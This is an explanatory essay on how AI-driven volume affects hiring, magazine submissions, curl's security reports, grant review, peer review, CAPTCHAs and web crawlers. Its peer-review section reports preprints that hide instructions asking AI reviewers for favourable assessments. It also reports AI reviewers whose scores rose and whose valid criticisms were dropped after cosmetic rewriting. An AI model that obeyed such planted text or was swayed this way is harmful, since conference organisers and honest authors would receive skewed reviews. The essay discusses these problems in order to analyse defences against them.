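Qian and Yu's remedy combines direct hiring on strong records with an optional report for some of the other applicants. The employer sets a very high requirement for the report. When skill ranges from 1 to 21, weaker applicants never find it worthwhile to go above 25, so a requirement of 25 admits only good applicants with a skill above 19, a tenth of the good ones. If skill ranged from 1 to 201, the requirement would be 205, and only a hundredth of the good applicants would meet it. To make room for applicants who meet the requirement, the employer slightly raises the bar for direct hiring.

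The second track rescues few people, and those who qualify spend nearly the whole value of the job on their reports. Hiring them is therefore worthwhile only if each is better than the person they replace by at least that much. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, hiring on records alone produces a value of 1.375, and the best possible rule adds about 0.01 divided by the spread of skill. The employer also needs to know roughly how far the most skilful applicants can push their reports, which changes with every new AI tool. If skill has no upper limit, the second track adds even less.

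The larger benefit comes from sparing everyone else the report. Suppose skill runs from 19 to 21, and an employer chooses people entirely by their records, then requires a report of 23 from those it chose. All of them can produce it, so the report doesn't affect who gets hired, but they put in effort worth an average of 81% of the job's value. If better tools raise skill to between 199 and 201 and the employer raises the requirement to 203, the average rises to 98%. Qian and Yu prove that effort can approach the full value of the job by constructing a case in which the employer would do just as well without the report.

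Automated reading makes the problem worse, because employers who have to read every report themselves have some reason to ask for fewer. However, the model assumes that a report can always be improved, and there is a limit to how good a cover letter can be. Once everyone's letter reaches that limit, letters no longer help employers tell applicants apart, but each one takes only seconds to produce. Take-home assignments leave much more room for wasted effort.

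### A cheap test before the interview

*Can labor markets function in the age of AI?* (Ashlagi, Johari and colleagues, 2026), which Qian and Yu discuss, models an employer who has to pay for a full evaluation. As AI makes applications less informative, the employer gives more weight to experience and may reject newcomers who would have done well. A fairly cheap assessment between the application and the full evaluation can give them another chance.

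Suppose a full evaluation costs $500, a good hire is worth $4,000, and one newcomer in ten would be good. Evaluating a newcomer is worth $400 on average, less than it costs, so the employer rejects them all. Suppose the employer can first give a $20 test, which 80% of the good newcomers and 20% of the others pass. Of 100 newcomers, 26 pass, including 8 good ones. Testing everybody and evaluating those 26 costs $15,000 and finds hires worth $32,000, so newcomers are worth considering again. But if AI lets 80% of the others pass too, passing no longer distinguishes the good newcomers, and the employer goes back to rejecting them all.

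The two papers therefore suit different circumstances. Ashlagi and colleagues' remedy needs a new test that AI hasn't undermined, while Qian and Yu use reports that applicants can already inflate. Where a good, cheap test exists, the test looks like the better choice for newcomers, because they don't have to give up almost the whole value of the job to prove themselves.

Employers can also ask for a signal that is scarce instead of difficult. Greenhouse lets a job seeker mark one application a month, across all the employers on its platform, as their "dream job". Fortune (2026) reports that people have marked nearly half a million applications this way, and that the company says those applicants get hired at roughly five times the rate of others. The mark probably doesn't cause all of that difference, since people tend to choose jobs that suit them. AI can't give applicants extra marks, so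 someone who sends 100 applications in a month can still mark only one, unless they open more accounts.

### AI interviews that found better matches

The best evidence that automated screening can give employers more information comes from a field experiment. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice agent or a choice between the two. According to Chicago Booth, the jobs were in customer service, and the researchers worked with the recruiting firm PSG Global Solutions. In every case, human recruiters decided whom to hire after assessing the interview and a standardised test.

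Applicants interviewed by the voice agent were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by humans. They were also more likely to start the job and, Fortune (2025) reported, to stay past 30 days. The people hired were no less productive. If the AI interviews had merely made unsuitable applicants look good, those hired should have performed worse or left sooner.

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gain to consistency. In the transcripts, the voice agent's interviews were more structured and varied less than the recruiters', though the agent still responded to what each person said. The agent's interviews also brought out more information relevant to hiring. A busy recruiter might forget to ask about night shifts, and the missing answer then has nothing to do with the applicant. Such omissions accumulate when many recruiters conduct thousands of interviews.

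These results may not apply to every kind of work. Talking to strangers is a large part of customer service, so the interview resembled the job more closely than it would for an accountant. The difference between groups of applicants also doesn't show that the total number of jobs rose, because some of the extra offers may have displaced others. Jabarian and Henkel first circulated their findings in 2025. The July 2026 version still reports the 12% gain, but it is based on the same experiment, so it isn't an independent replication.

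Interviews may also become less informative as applicants adapt. HR Dive reports that 32% of American hiring managers had caught applicants using AI scripts during interviews or suspected them of it. A voice agent that asks similar questions thousands of times may be easier to prepare for than a group of human recruiters, so the consistency that helped in the experiment could become a weakness.

Applicants seem less hostile to AI interviews than one might expect. When the experiment offered a choice, 78% chose the voice agent. Survey results are more mixed. Axios reports that 38% of American applicants had walked away from a job because it included an AI interview, and in Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026), 46% wanted the option of a human interviewer. The experiment's applicants sought a particular kind of job, for which an AI interview may be more acceptable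 than for a senior position.

Ophir Samson, who runs voice AI at Greenhouse, argues that without an AI interview, most applicants would get no conversation at all. This is a good argument in the case of newcomers with thin résumés. But at 15 minutes each, interviewing everyone would take applicants more than 48 hours for every American hire, given Greenhouse's figure of 194 applications per hire. The employer would barely notice this use of applicants' time, as with Qian and Yu's unnecessary reports. The interviews would discourage mass applications, since someone who sends 100 would have to sit through 25 hours of interviews, but only as long as applicants can't send voice agents of their own.

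### Real people rejected as fakes

Cawley's *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (24 November 2026) said in its headline that 90% of recruiters "admit they turned away real candidates they thought were AI". The figure matches Greenhouse's survey, published as the *2026 Future of Hiring Employer Report*. According to Kitson, 89% of the 500 respondents in the UK and Ireland *believed* they had turned away real candidates because their applications seemed fake or AI-generated. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) describes what appears to be the full survey, which covered 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the UK, Ireland, the United States, Germany and Australia.

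The figure gives the share of employers who think they have made such a mistake, not the share of applicants who were harmed by one. A recruiter who handles 2,200 honest applications and wrongly rejects one in a thousand has an 89% chance of making at least one mistake. A recruiter who wrongly rejects one in ten is practically certain to. Both could give the same answer, so the survey can't show whether these mistakes are rare or routine. Respondents also had little way of knowing whether they had made one, because a recruiter who rejects an application as fake seldom finds out who sent it.

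Greenhouse also has a commercial interest in the survey's results. It recently bought Ezra AI Labs, an AI interviewing company, and its chief executive presented voice interviews for every applicant as the solution when the survey came out. The responses could still be accurate, and other evidence also suggests recruiters are unsure of their filters. Axios reports that only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't weeding out qualified candidates.

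These errors do the most harm if they always fall on the same people, which can happen when many employers use the same detector. Those employers then all reject the people it misjudges, who will probably never learn why. Some may start using AI to make their writing sound more human, or send many more applications.

In Kitson's article, 90% of employers had changed their hiring process because of fake or AI-generated applications, and nearly half of those had added another human interview. The extra interview can catch a fake applicant who got through the filter, but it can't help a real one whom the filter rejected. An employer could estimate how many real, suitable applicants its filter rejects by calling a random sample of the people it turned away. Fifty ten-minute calls take just over eight hours, and if 5 of the 50 people are real and suitable, the filter is probably rejecting hundreds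 of such people for every few thousand it turns away.

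## Editors, scientific reviewers and software maintainers under a flood of submissions, from 2023

Magazine editors, scientific reviewers and the maintainers of free software have fewer options than a large employer, which can buy screening software and loses little by rejecting a good applicant. They are few, many work unpaid, and they have to read closely. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who founded the data transfer program curl, explained that judging one security report takes hours or even days and usually involves several people. His security team had seven members and received three or four reports a week.

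If each report takes three people two hours, four reports a week require 24 hours of work. In October 2026, about ten new reports a day arrived for several days in a row, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October. At that rate, the team would need to work 60 hours a day, but seven people working eight hours each have only 56.

### Clarkesworld closes to submissions

*Clarkesworld*, a science fiction and fantasy magazine, pays its writers and accepts stories from anyone. Before October 2022 its editor, Neil Clarke, banned fewer than 25 people a month, mostly for plagiarism. After ChatGPT's release, he banned 50 people in December and just under 120 in January 2023, Fast Company Middle East reported. By mid-February, 38% of the month's submissions had led to bans. On 20 February more than 50 submissions arrived before noon, and Clarke stopped accepting new ones. By then he had received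 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023).

The machine-written stories were very poor and easy for Clarke to reject, but they were arriving so fast that he expected twice the usual number of submissions by the end of the month. He blamed people who teach others to make quick money online, some of whom had listed the magazine as a place to send stories generated by ChatGPT.

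Clarke went through the alternatives in *A Concerning Trend* (2023), which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Commercial detectors made too many mistakes and cost more than a short fiction magazine could afford. Accepting stories only at certain times of year would help only briefly, if at all. Other editors might invite only authors they knew, or block regions that sent a lot of spam. Clarke worried that this would keep out new and international writers.

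Clarke reopened submissions in March 2023 with a filter he had written himself. It sends suspicious stories to a separate queue that only he reads, so the magazine's other readers can get on with the rest. If he thinks the filter has made a mistake, he moves the story back, and the magazine has published some of these. He bans an author only when he is certain. The filter isn't meant to save time and has added substantially to his work, but the magazine has since coped with much worse surges than the one that made it close submissions.

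In *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (2026), Clarke writes that when he remains unsure about a story, he rejects it and flags the author for closer checks in future. An honest writer whose story looks machine-made therefore loses more than time, so Clarke seems to understate the harm when he says that the worst that happens to a wrongly sorted story is a delay of up to a couple of weeks. He is confident that none of the stories he rejected this way would have got further anyway, but he reads them already knowing that they look suspicious.

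The magazine received 14,805 submissions in 2025, not counting those that led to bans. That was about 130 a month more than in 2024. The number of suspicious stories rose by about the same amount, so they account for roughly all of the growth. Dealing with AI takes so much of Clarke's time that he has also had to postpone short submission periods for stories in other languages, which had worked very well. Writers who would have submitted during those periods lose that chance without their work ever going through the filter.

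### curl stops paying for bug reports

Phones, cars, televisions and many online services contain curl. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg estimates that it has perhaps 30 billion installations. From April 2019, people who reported a real security flaw in curl could earn a reward, called a bug bounty. The programme paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each.

In earlier years, more than 15% of reports had described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, largely because people were submitting flaws that language models had made up. Even with a 5% chance of being real, a report had an expected payout of about $57, and its sender could generate it in minutes.

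Stenberg first tried to make sure that a person had researched each report. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he asked submitters to declare whether they had used AI, and people admitted it in three or four reports and then stopped. Public shaming helped, but not enough, and those he banned could open a new account the next day.

People also kept suggesting that curl charge for each report. Stenberg decided against it because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a charge would keep out some people who had found real flaws. A small charge would probably have failed anyway while the reward existed, since a charge of $10 would be much less than the expected reward of $57.

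Curl's rewards for bug reports ended on 31 January 2026. The Internet Bug Bounty, a separate project, had been paying them, so the maintainers saved no money and were only trying to save time. It wasn't obvious that ending the rewards would reduce the number of reports, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports and had seen no meaningful increase. Money therefore can't fully explain why curl received so many.

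At first the number of reports dropped substantially. But curl had also moved its reporting from the HackerOne platform to GitHub, and some senders may not have known where to go. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, and reports picked up again. By May curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025.

These reports were much better. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post by Stenberg, puts the share confirmed at 15–16%. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (October 2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI. The models improved so soon after the rewards ended that nobody can say how much of the change in quality came from better models and how much from ending the rewards.

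Better reports made the overload worse. When the maintainers received three or four reports a week and confirmed under 5% of them, they had roughly one real vulnerability to handle every six weeks. Now that they receive one a day and confirm 15%, they have about one a week. They can close a false report once they disprove it, but a real one requires them to write a fix, work out when the flaw was introduced and publish an advisory. By May, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this work, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

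Unlike an editor, who can turn down a good story, a software maintainer can't responsibly turn down a true report of a security flaw, because the flaw endangers users whoever or whatever found it. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that ignoring even minor flaws doesn't work, because somebody can appeal to the international programme that catalogues vulnerabilities and get them listed anyway.

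The maintainers decided instead to share the work. Since 26 October 2026 they have asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Attackers can now read about these flaws before a fix is available, which puts curl's users at some added risk. The maintainers also limited each contributor to two open pull requests (proposed changes to the code), whether or not the contributor uses AI.

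In late October, a curl maintainer signed the project up for a free scanning service run by Anthropic. On 5 November it reported 45 vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg sorts them in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw | 1 |

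So 41 of the 45 findings identified something worth fixing, but most were problems that no user had ever run into. The confirmed share was 11% also partly because the project had begun to apply stricter standards for what counts as a vulnerability. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still waiting, and Stenberg was considering leaving the programme if the findings stayed this trivial.

He had reasoned that if curl hadn't asked for the scan, somebody else would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately. That makes signing up a mild case of defensive adoption, even though none of the likely reporters were abusers. Curl's experience with the security company Aisle was better. According to *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Aisle's AI tools led to 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year, more than anyone else had found. Aisle's staff checked the findings and contributed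 several dozen changes to curl's code, so the maintainers had less to do.

### Six grant applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund medical research, and other scientists review the applications. In August 2025 the NIH (2025) announced that they would consider no more than six applications a year from any principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. The limit took effect with applications due on 25 September 2025. It covers renewals and resubmissions, but not training or conference grants.

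The NIH expected the limit to affect relatively few people. It is also easy to enforce, because staff only have to count applications. Investigators apply through an institution under their real names, so they can't get around the limit by opening a new account, as a banned curl reporter can get around a ban.

Under the same notice, the NIH also won't consider applications that AI has "substantially developed". Staff can't enforce this rule by counting applications. If they detect AI after awarding a grant, they can refer the researcher for a misconduct investigation and even terminate the grant, so a false positive could do serious harm. Honest applicants also have more to sign, since investigators at the University of California, San Francisco, must certify that AI didn't substantially develop any section, according to *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

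A limit on applications per person doesn't cap the total. If 1,000 researchers use AI to go from sending two applications each to six, all within the limit, reviewers get 6,000 instead of 2,000.

### How much of peer review AI already writes

Journals and conferences ask other researchers, usually unpaid, to judge each paper they receive. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 230 publications and official records on how AI has affected this system. At the journal *Organization Science*, submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT's release, and a detector rated much of the increase as heavily AI-assisted. At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, annual growth in submissions went from 25% to 59%, which cut the doubling time from about three years to eighteen months. Some of this growth must come from the boom in AI research itself.

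It is less clear how much AI increases an individual researcher's output. A study of 2.1 million preprints linked AI use to increases of 36% to 60%, depending on the repository. It counted each author as an AI user from the first paper that a detector flagged. Critics replied that researchers already writing more papers are more likely to have one flagged, and they found similar increases in simulations where AI had no effect.

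Estimates of how much text AI writes depend heavily on the method. Wang and colleagues report these:

| Text | Estimated share | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Position papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 | 28.2% with the highest AI score | Detector applied to whole papers |
| The same papers | 12.7% with high confidence | Detector applied to 100-word passages |
| Reviews at four conferences after ChatGPT's release | 6.5–16.9% of text substantially modified by AI | Statistical patterns across many reviews |
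| Reviews at ICLR 2024 | At least 15.8% AI-assisted | AI use inferred, not observed |

How the organisers divided the text determined whether about 150 of the 969 position papers looked machine-written. The figures for reviews are also old, and the present share is probably higher. At ICLR 2024, papers that received an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers that didn't. Among borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points.

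As in hiring, AI-text detectors are less reliable when the rules permit some AI help. In tests on 50,156 reviews, commercial detectors caught most of those written entirely by AI, but they also flagged some that people had written and then polished with AI, which the rules allowed.

To test whether a reviewer used a language model to write a review, conference organisers can instead hide a marker in the manuscript that causes the model to include a rare phrase or citation. In experiments, markers that used random citations showed up in 98.6% of the models' reviews. ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, used such markers to check reviewers who had agreed not to use language models, and people verified the results before imposing sanctions. A reviewer who works unaided is very unlikely to produce the phrase by chance, so false positives should be rare. But the method misses many other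 uses of AI, and reviewers who know about it can look for ways around it.

### Experiments with AI help for reviewers

ICLR 2025 tested an AI system that offered reviewers optional suggestions for improving their reviews. The system didn't write reviews or change scores. Reviewers revised 5,031 (27%) of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions. Judges found the revised reviews clearer and more informative, and the suggestions led to more discussion between authors and reviewers.

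The AAAI-26 conference gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review a clearly labelled AI review. Generating them all took less than 24 hours. In 5,834 survey responses, participants often preferred these reviews to human ones for technical accuracy. The AI reviews supplemented the human ones and contained no score or recommendation, so AAAI gained more criticism of each paper but still needed as many people.

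Wang and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether AI could replace some human reviewers. In a study of 82 papers from *Nature* journals, GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human review. But its individual criticisms were less often correct. AI reviews also resembled one another much more than human reviews did, so several AI reviews of a paper may identify fewer distinct problems than the same number of human reviews.

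In another experiment, researchers altered accepted papers so that the evidence no longer supported the claims. The AI reviewers' scores changed no more than they did after harmless rewording. In a randomised study of whether teams could check that published research was reproducible, human teams scored 94%, AI-assisted teams 91% and AI-led teams about 37%.

Newer models may well do better than the ones in these experiments. At curl, AI-assisted reports went from mostly invented to mostly accurate within months. But reviewers often can't test a scientific claim as quickly as a maintainer can run code to check a reported bug. In one controlled study, access to a paper's code, logs and experimental records raised the accuracy of audits from 55% to 82%.

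### Papers written to sway the AI reviewer

In July 2025 an audit found 18 preprints with hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for favourable assessments or particular comments. Some conferences treat hiding such instructions as misconduct. Software can defend against them fairly easily by comparing the text people see with the text a model receives. Some AI reviewers remain vulnerable.

Ordinary rewriting is harder to police. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly revised a paper's presentation in response to an AI reviewer's feedback, without changing its methods, data or results. This raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. In a second study, rewriting that didn't change the scientific content raised scores by an average of 0.45 points. Some such rewriting makes a paper easier to understand, which is a good reason for a higher score, but in the first study the AI reviewers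 sometimes also dropped criticisms of weaknesses that remained.

If conferences relied on AI scores, honest authors would also have a reason to tailor their writing to the model, as sellers do for AI shopping answers. A gain of half a point could decide a borderline case. AAAI leaves scores out of its AI reviews, which limits what an author can gain this way. There is still little evidence that anyone has changed an official decision by manipulating an AI reviewer.

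Wang and colleagues conclude that safeguards tend to shift the burden instead of removing it. A stricter detector, for example, flags more honest authors, and several studies raise particular concern about non-native English speakers. Someone then has to investigate the flags and hear appeals. AI can save reviewers drafting time, but they have to check what it wrote, and using an outside service may expose an unpublished manuscript. A safeguard may also continue to burden ordinary authors while people who are good at evading it escape.

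The survey found very few academic studies that followed what people did after a real safeguard was introduced. Clarke and Stenberg provide some of that evidence. Clarke has had to change his filter regularly for two years as the patterns shifted, and people sending reports to Stenberg stopped admitting to AI use almost as soon as he asked about it.

### Who bears the cost

These gatekeepers have tried or considered six main responses:

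| Response | Who bears most of the cost | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Closing | Every honest contributor | When the gatekeeper reopens |
| Quota | Honest people with a lot to submit | When one person can pose as many |
| Fee or deposit | People with little money or no easy way to pay | When a submission is worth more than the charge |
| Vouching by known contributors | Newcomers without contacts, and those asked to vouch | When people vouch carelessly or for money |
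| Detection | Honest people it flags, and whoever checks the flags | When machine-made work looks like human work |
| AI triage | Authors it misjudges, and whoever hears their appeals | When authors learn what the model likes |

Vouching appeals to overworked gatekeepers because other people do the first check. Stenberg expects curl will need to rely more on reporters' reputations, including how they have behaved in other projects. As in hiring, this is hard on capable beginners, who have no record yet. An editor at Strange Horizons, another science fiction magazine, prefers to trust new writers who say they haven't used AI, even if they have no publishing history, which leaves the editor with the risk that some are lying.

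Some conferences require authors to review other people's papers. This adds reviewers, who are scarce, and unlike a submission fee it doesn't exclude authors who have no money. But first-time authors may not be qualified to review, and reluctant reviewers may hand the job to a language model.

To compare a quota with a fee, suppose a magazine pays $500 for each story it accepts and takes five minutes to judge each submission. An honest newcomer writes eight stories a year, each with a 1% chance of acceptance, so each submission is worth $5 on average. A bulk submitter generates 1,000 stories at almost no cost, each with a 0.01% chance, so each is worth 5 cents.

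| Rule | Newcomer sends | Newcomer's expected gain | Bulk submitter sends | Bulk submitter's expected gain | Editor's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8 | $40 | 1,000 | $50 | 84 hours |
| $1 fee | 8 | $32 | 0 | $0 | 40 minutes |
| Six a year per person | 6 | $30 | 6 | $0.30 | 1 hour |
| Six a year per account, bulk submitter opens 100 | 6 | $30 | 600 | $30 | 50.5 hours |

The fee looks slightly better than the quota for both the newcomer and the editor, and it doesn't require anyone to check identities. But a less practised writer, with one chance in 500 of acceptance, would expect to earn only $1 from a submission and would gain nothing after paying the fee. A deposit that the editor returns for honest work, like the attention bonds once proposed for email, would spare this writer the fee, but the editor would then have to decide who had been honest, which Clarke finds so hard.

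The fee also fails if the software improves. Suppose each generated story has one chance in 200 and is worth $2.50. The bulk submitter pays the $1 fee 1,000 times and still gains $1,500, and the editor's workload returns to 84 hours. Only a fee of at least $2.50 would stop this, and it would cost the newcomer half of the expected $40. A quota of six stories per verified person still limits the bulk submitter to six, worth $15 in total.

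Neither rule works well for security reports. A person who has already reported six flaws may find a seventh that endangers millions of users, and a quota could delay that report. Curl's maintainers limit how many code changes a contributor can have open, but not how many vulnerabilities anyone can report.

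## Websites, crawlers and AI agents, from the CAPTCHA to 2026

Visitors who submit nothing can still overwhelm a website, because every page they open uses computing time and bandwidth. Bots also open accounts in bulk, post advertisements as comments and buy up concert tickets. Website owners are the gatekeepers here, and for about twenty years they usually defended their sites by asking visitors to prove they were human.

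### The price of passing for human

A CAPTCHA is a test that people can pass easily and computers, ideally, can't. Software creates and marks it, so it costs the website's owner almost nothing. The earliest CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters for the visitor to type.

Bot operators could get past CAPTCHAs with software that recognised the letters, or by paying people to type them. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied the market for both methods, buying solutions from eight services and signing up as workers. Software turned out to be a poor investment, because a website could switch to new images once a program started to succeed. They estimated that a $10,000 program that solved 30% of its puzzles would have to attempt more than 65 million before it became cheaper than hiring people.

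Human CAPTCHA solvers were so cheap because the work could go to whichever country had the lowest wages. Workers' pay fell from as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to 75 cents, and sometimes 50 cents, in 2010. Customers paid between $1 and $20 per thousand. A typical answer arrived in 14 seconds, and most services got 86–89% right.

At the lowest price, getting past a CAPTCHA cost a tenth of a cent, which is enough to stop some abuse. Suppose a spammer can send 100 messages from a free email account before the provider closes it. Sending a million messages then requires 10,000 accounts and $10 worth of solved CAPTCHAs, more than the roughly $8 per million that the Storm botnet's pharmacy spam brought in. The same cost would do little to deter a fraudster who can make a dollar from each account.

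An honest visitor who spends ten seconds on a CAPTCHA gives up time worth 2 cents at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, twenty times what the abuser pays. A CAPTCHA is therefore the reverse of a costly signal, which should burden abusers more than honest visitors.

### When bots became better at the test

Machine learning later made hired solvers unnecessary in many cases. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 people solve ten CAPTCHAs each and compared the results with the best published attacks (*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, 2023).

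| Type of CAPTCHA | People's time | People's accuracy | Bots' time | Bots' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 50–84% | Under 1 second | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3–5 seconds | 71–85% | 1.4 seconds | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |

The comparison is rough, because the bots' results come from earlier papers, some of them years old, and the bots didn't attempt the same puzzles as the people. For distorted text, "accuracy" means how often people agreed with one another, which rises a lot if capitalisation is ignored. Even so, a CAPTCHA needs people to do much better than bots, and they didn't on any of these types.

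In a follow-up experiment, 174 of 574 paid participants left before finishing. Every group had to solve CAPTCHAs, so nobody knows how many would have left without them. An online shop would still have reason to worry about losing customers to CAPTCHAs.

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023), in *Dazed & Confused*, estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on Google's reCAPTCHA since 2009. That is equivalent to about 29,000 people working full-time for those 14 years. The researchers timed more than 3,600 users at a Californian university, mostly students, who took an average of 3.5 seconds with the current version. They assumed that people had solved 100 million reCAPTCHAs a day throughout the period, a figure from 2010. The total is a rough estimate and could easily be too low, since use has probably grown and students are fast.

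The same paper concludes that reCAPTCHA provides no real security. That goes too far, because a test that bots can pass may still make them more expensive to run. The paper is more convincing about the checkbox, where Google decides whether to accept the click largely by examining the visitor's browser and cookies. By then, the CAPTCHA had become a form of bot detection, with a puzzle for visitors who looked suspicious.

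### Crawlers that read everything

A crawler is a bot that follows links and copies the pages it finds. Search engines have always used crawlers, and most website owners welcomed them because they brought readers. Companies that train AI models or answer questions from the web also need pages, but they send fewer readers in return.

The burden is heaviest on sites that build pages on request. Suppose a small software project has 2,000 files and 5,000 recorded changes. Its website can show every file as it stood after every change, which makes ten million possible pages. People look at a few hundred of them, but a crawler that follows every link requests them all. If each page takes a twentieth of a second to build, the server needs almost six days of computing time. Several crawlers may do this at once, and they may repeat it later.

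Bots raise costs for large sites too. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots made about 35% of page views but caused 65% of its most expensive traffic. Servers around the world keep copies of the popular pages that people mostly read, but bots also read obscure ones. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, said that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024, costing it more than $5,000.

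Much of this crawling is useless even to the crawler's owner. *Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Galilee, Papper and Galloni of Cloudflare, reports billions of requests by well-behaved bots for pages that hadn't changed. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for millions of websites. A site could prevent some of these requests by publishing a list of recent changes, if crawlers checked it.

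Since 1994, website owners have been able to publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a site that bots should avoid, but compliance is voluntary. This worked fairly well while there were few large crawlers and their owners wanted to stay on good terms with publishers. A company collecting training data has less to lose by ignoring the file, and one that obeys it ends up with less data than a competitor that doesn't. A site owner also has to know a crawler's name to exclude it without excluding every other bot, and a crawler can give a false name.

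Companies also disagree about what robots.txt covers. Perplexity, an AI search company, says its fetcher generally ignores the file because it retrieves pages that users have asked for. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Cloudflare had set up new websites that forbade all bots, and Perplexity's service could still describe what was on them. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had attributed other companies' traffic to it. A website owner who sees only the disguised requests cannot settle such a dispute.

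### Puzzles, mazes and blocks

In January 2025 the programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis, after Amazon's crawler had overloaded Iaso's own server. Anubis stands in front of a website and gives each new browser a proof-of-work puzzle, as Hashcash would have done for email senders. A browser that solves it receives a cookie that lets it read the site freely for some days. Many free software projects adopted Anubis within months. When the desktop project GNOME tried it, 81,000 requests arrived in two and a half hours and only about 3% got through. Most of the rest probably came from bots, though some may have come from people who gave up or whose browsers don't run scripts.

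Anubis seems to work mainly by detecting crude bots, since many crawlers don't run scripts at all. The computation costs too little to explain its success. A puzzle at Anubis's usual setting takes about 65,000 attempts. A server that makes two million attempts a second could solve a million such puzzles in about nine hours, which at 5 cents an hour costs less than 50 cents. A crawler that keeps its cookie needs to solve far fewer. Crawlers' owners can also make them run scripts, and in August 2025 Codeberg, a non-profit that hosts free software, reported that crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles. Harder puzzles would mostly be a burden on people with old phones, much as Laurie and Clayton warned about email.

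Decoy pages are meant to waste the crawler's time instead. A program called Nepenthes generates an endless maze of pages that link only to one another. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, introduced in March 2025, gives suspected bots links to machine-written pages, which are hidden from human visitors. Anything that follows several of these links in a row is almost certainly a bot, so Cloudflare can also use the maze to identify crawlers. Identifying crawlers is a better use of the maze than wasting their time, because the site or its provider pays to serve the pages, and a crawler's owner can limit how many it fetches per site. There is little good data on how much crawling the mazes prevent.

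Network-level blocking stops a bot before it reaches the website. The owner routes all traffic through a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai, which compares each visitor with what it has seen elsewhere. This takes the owner very little work. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers, who can choose to admit them. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* describes a newer Cloudflare tool, Precursor, that monitors how a visitor behaves throughout a session. This should catch bots that pass a single test, but it also means monitoring human visitors.

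### Counting the bots

Bots now make more than half of all page requests, according to the companies that measure them. Cloudflare's figure for June 2026 was 57.5%. Thales (2026), a French technology company that sells bot protection, puts the share at just over half for 2025, and IET's *AI bots account for more than half of all web traffic* gives the figure as 53%.

The two companies watch different websites and count different things. Cloudflare's percentage covers requests for HTML pages, as VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* explains, and leaves out images, video and much of the traffic from apps. Thales describes its figure as a share of all web traffic. The difference between 53% and 57.5% is therefore not a reliable measure of growth from 2025 to 2026. It is also uncertain when bot traffic overtook human traffic. Thales puts the date in 2023,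 and Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called the company's data "a bit messy" on this point.

Request counts are also a poor measure of how people use the web. Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online* points out that people still account for most of the time spent online. Suppose ten people looking for a flight open five pages each, and an eleventh sends an AI agent that opens 50. The agent makes half of the requests, although ten of the eleven people did their own searching.

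Most of these bots aren't AI, despite the IET headline. AI bots made an average of 4.2% of HTML requests on Cloudflare's network in 2025. Akamai's *AI Bots Threaten the Foundation of Web-Based Business Models* (2025) reports that they made up nearly 1% of its bot traffic, even after growing by 300% in a year. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a 7,851% increase in traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms, which is possible only from a tiny base.

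All these shares depend on the accuracy of the detectors, which count a bot as a person if it imitates one successfully. If Cloudflare's detector missed one bot in ten and never mistook a person for a bot, the true bot share would be 64% instead of 57.5%.

### Customers who send an agent

AI agents can now visit websites on behalf of customers. A person might ask an agent to find a pair of size 43 walking boots for under $100 and buy them. Bot detection has traditionally treated bots as intruders rather than customers, but a shop that blocks this agent loses the sale.

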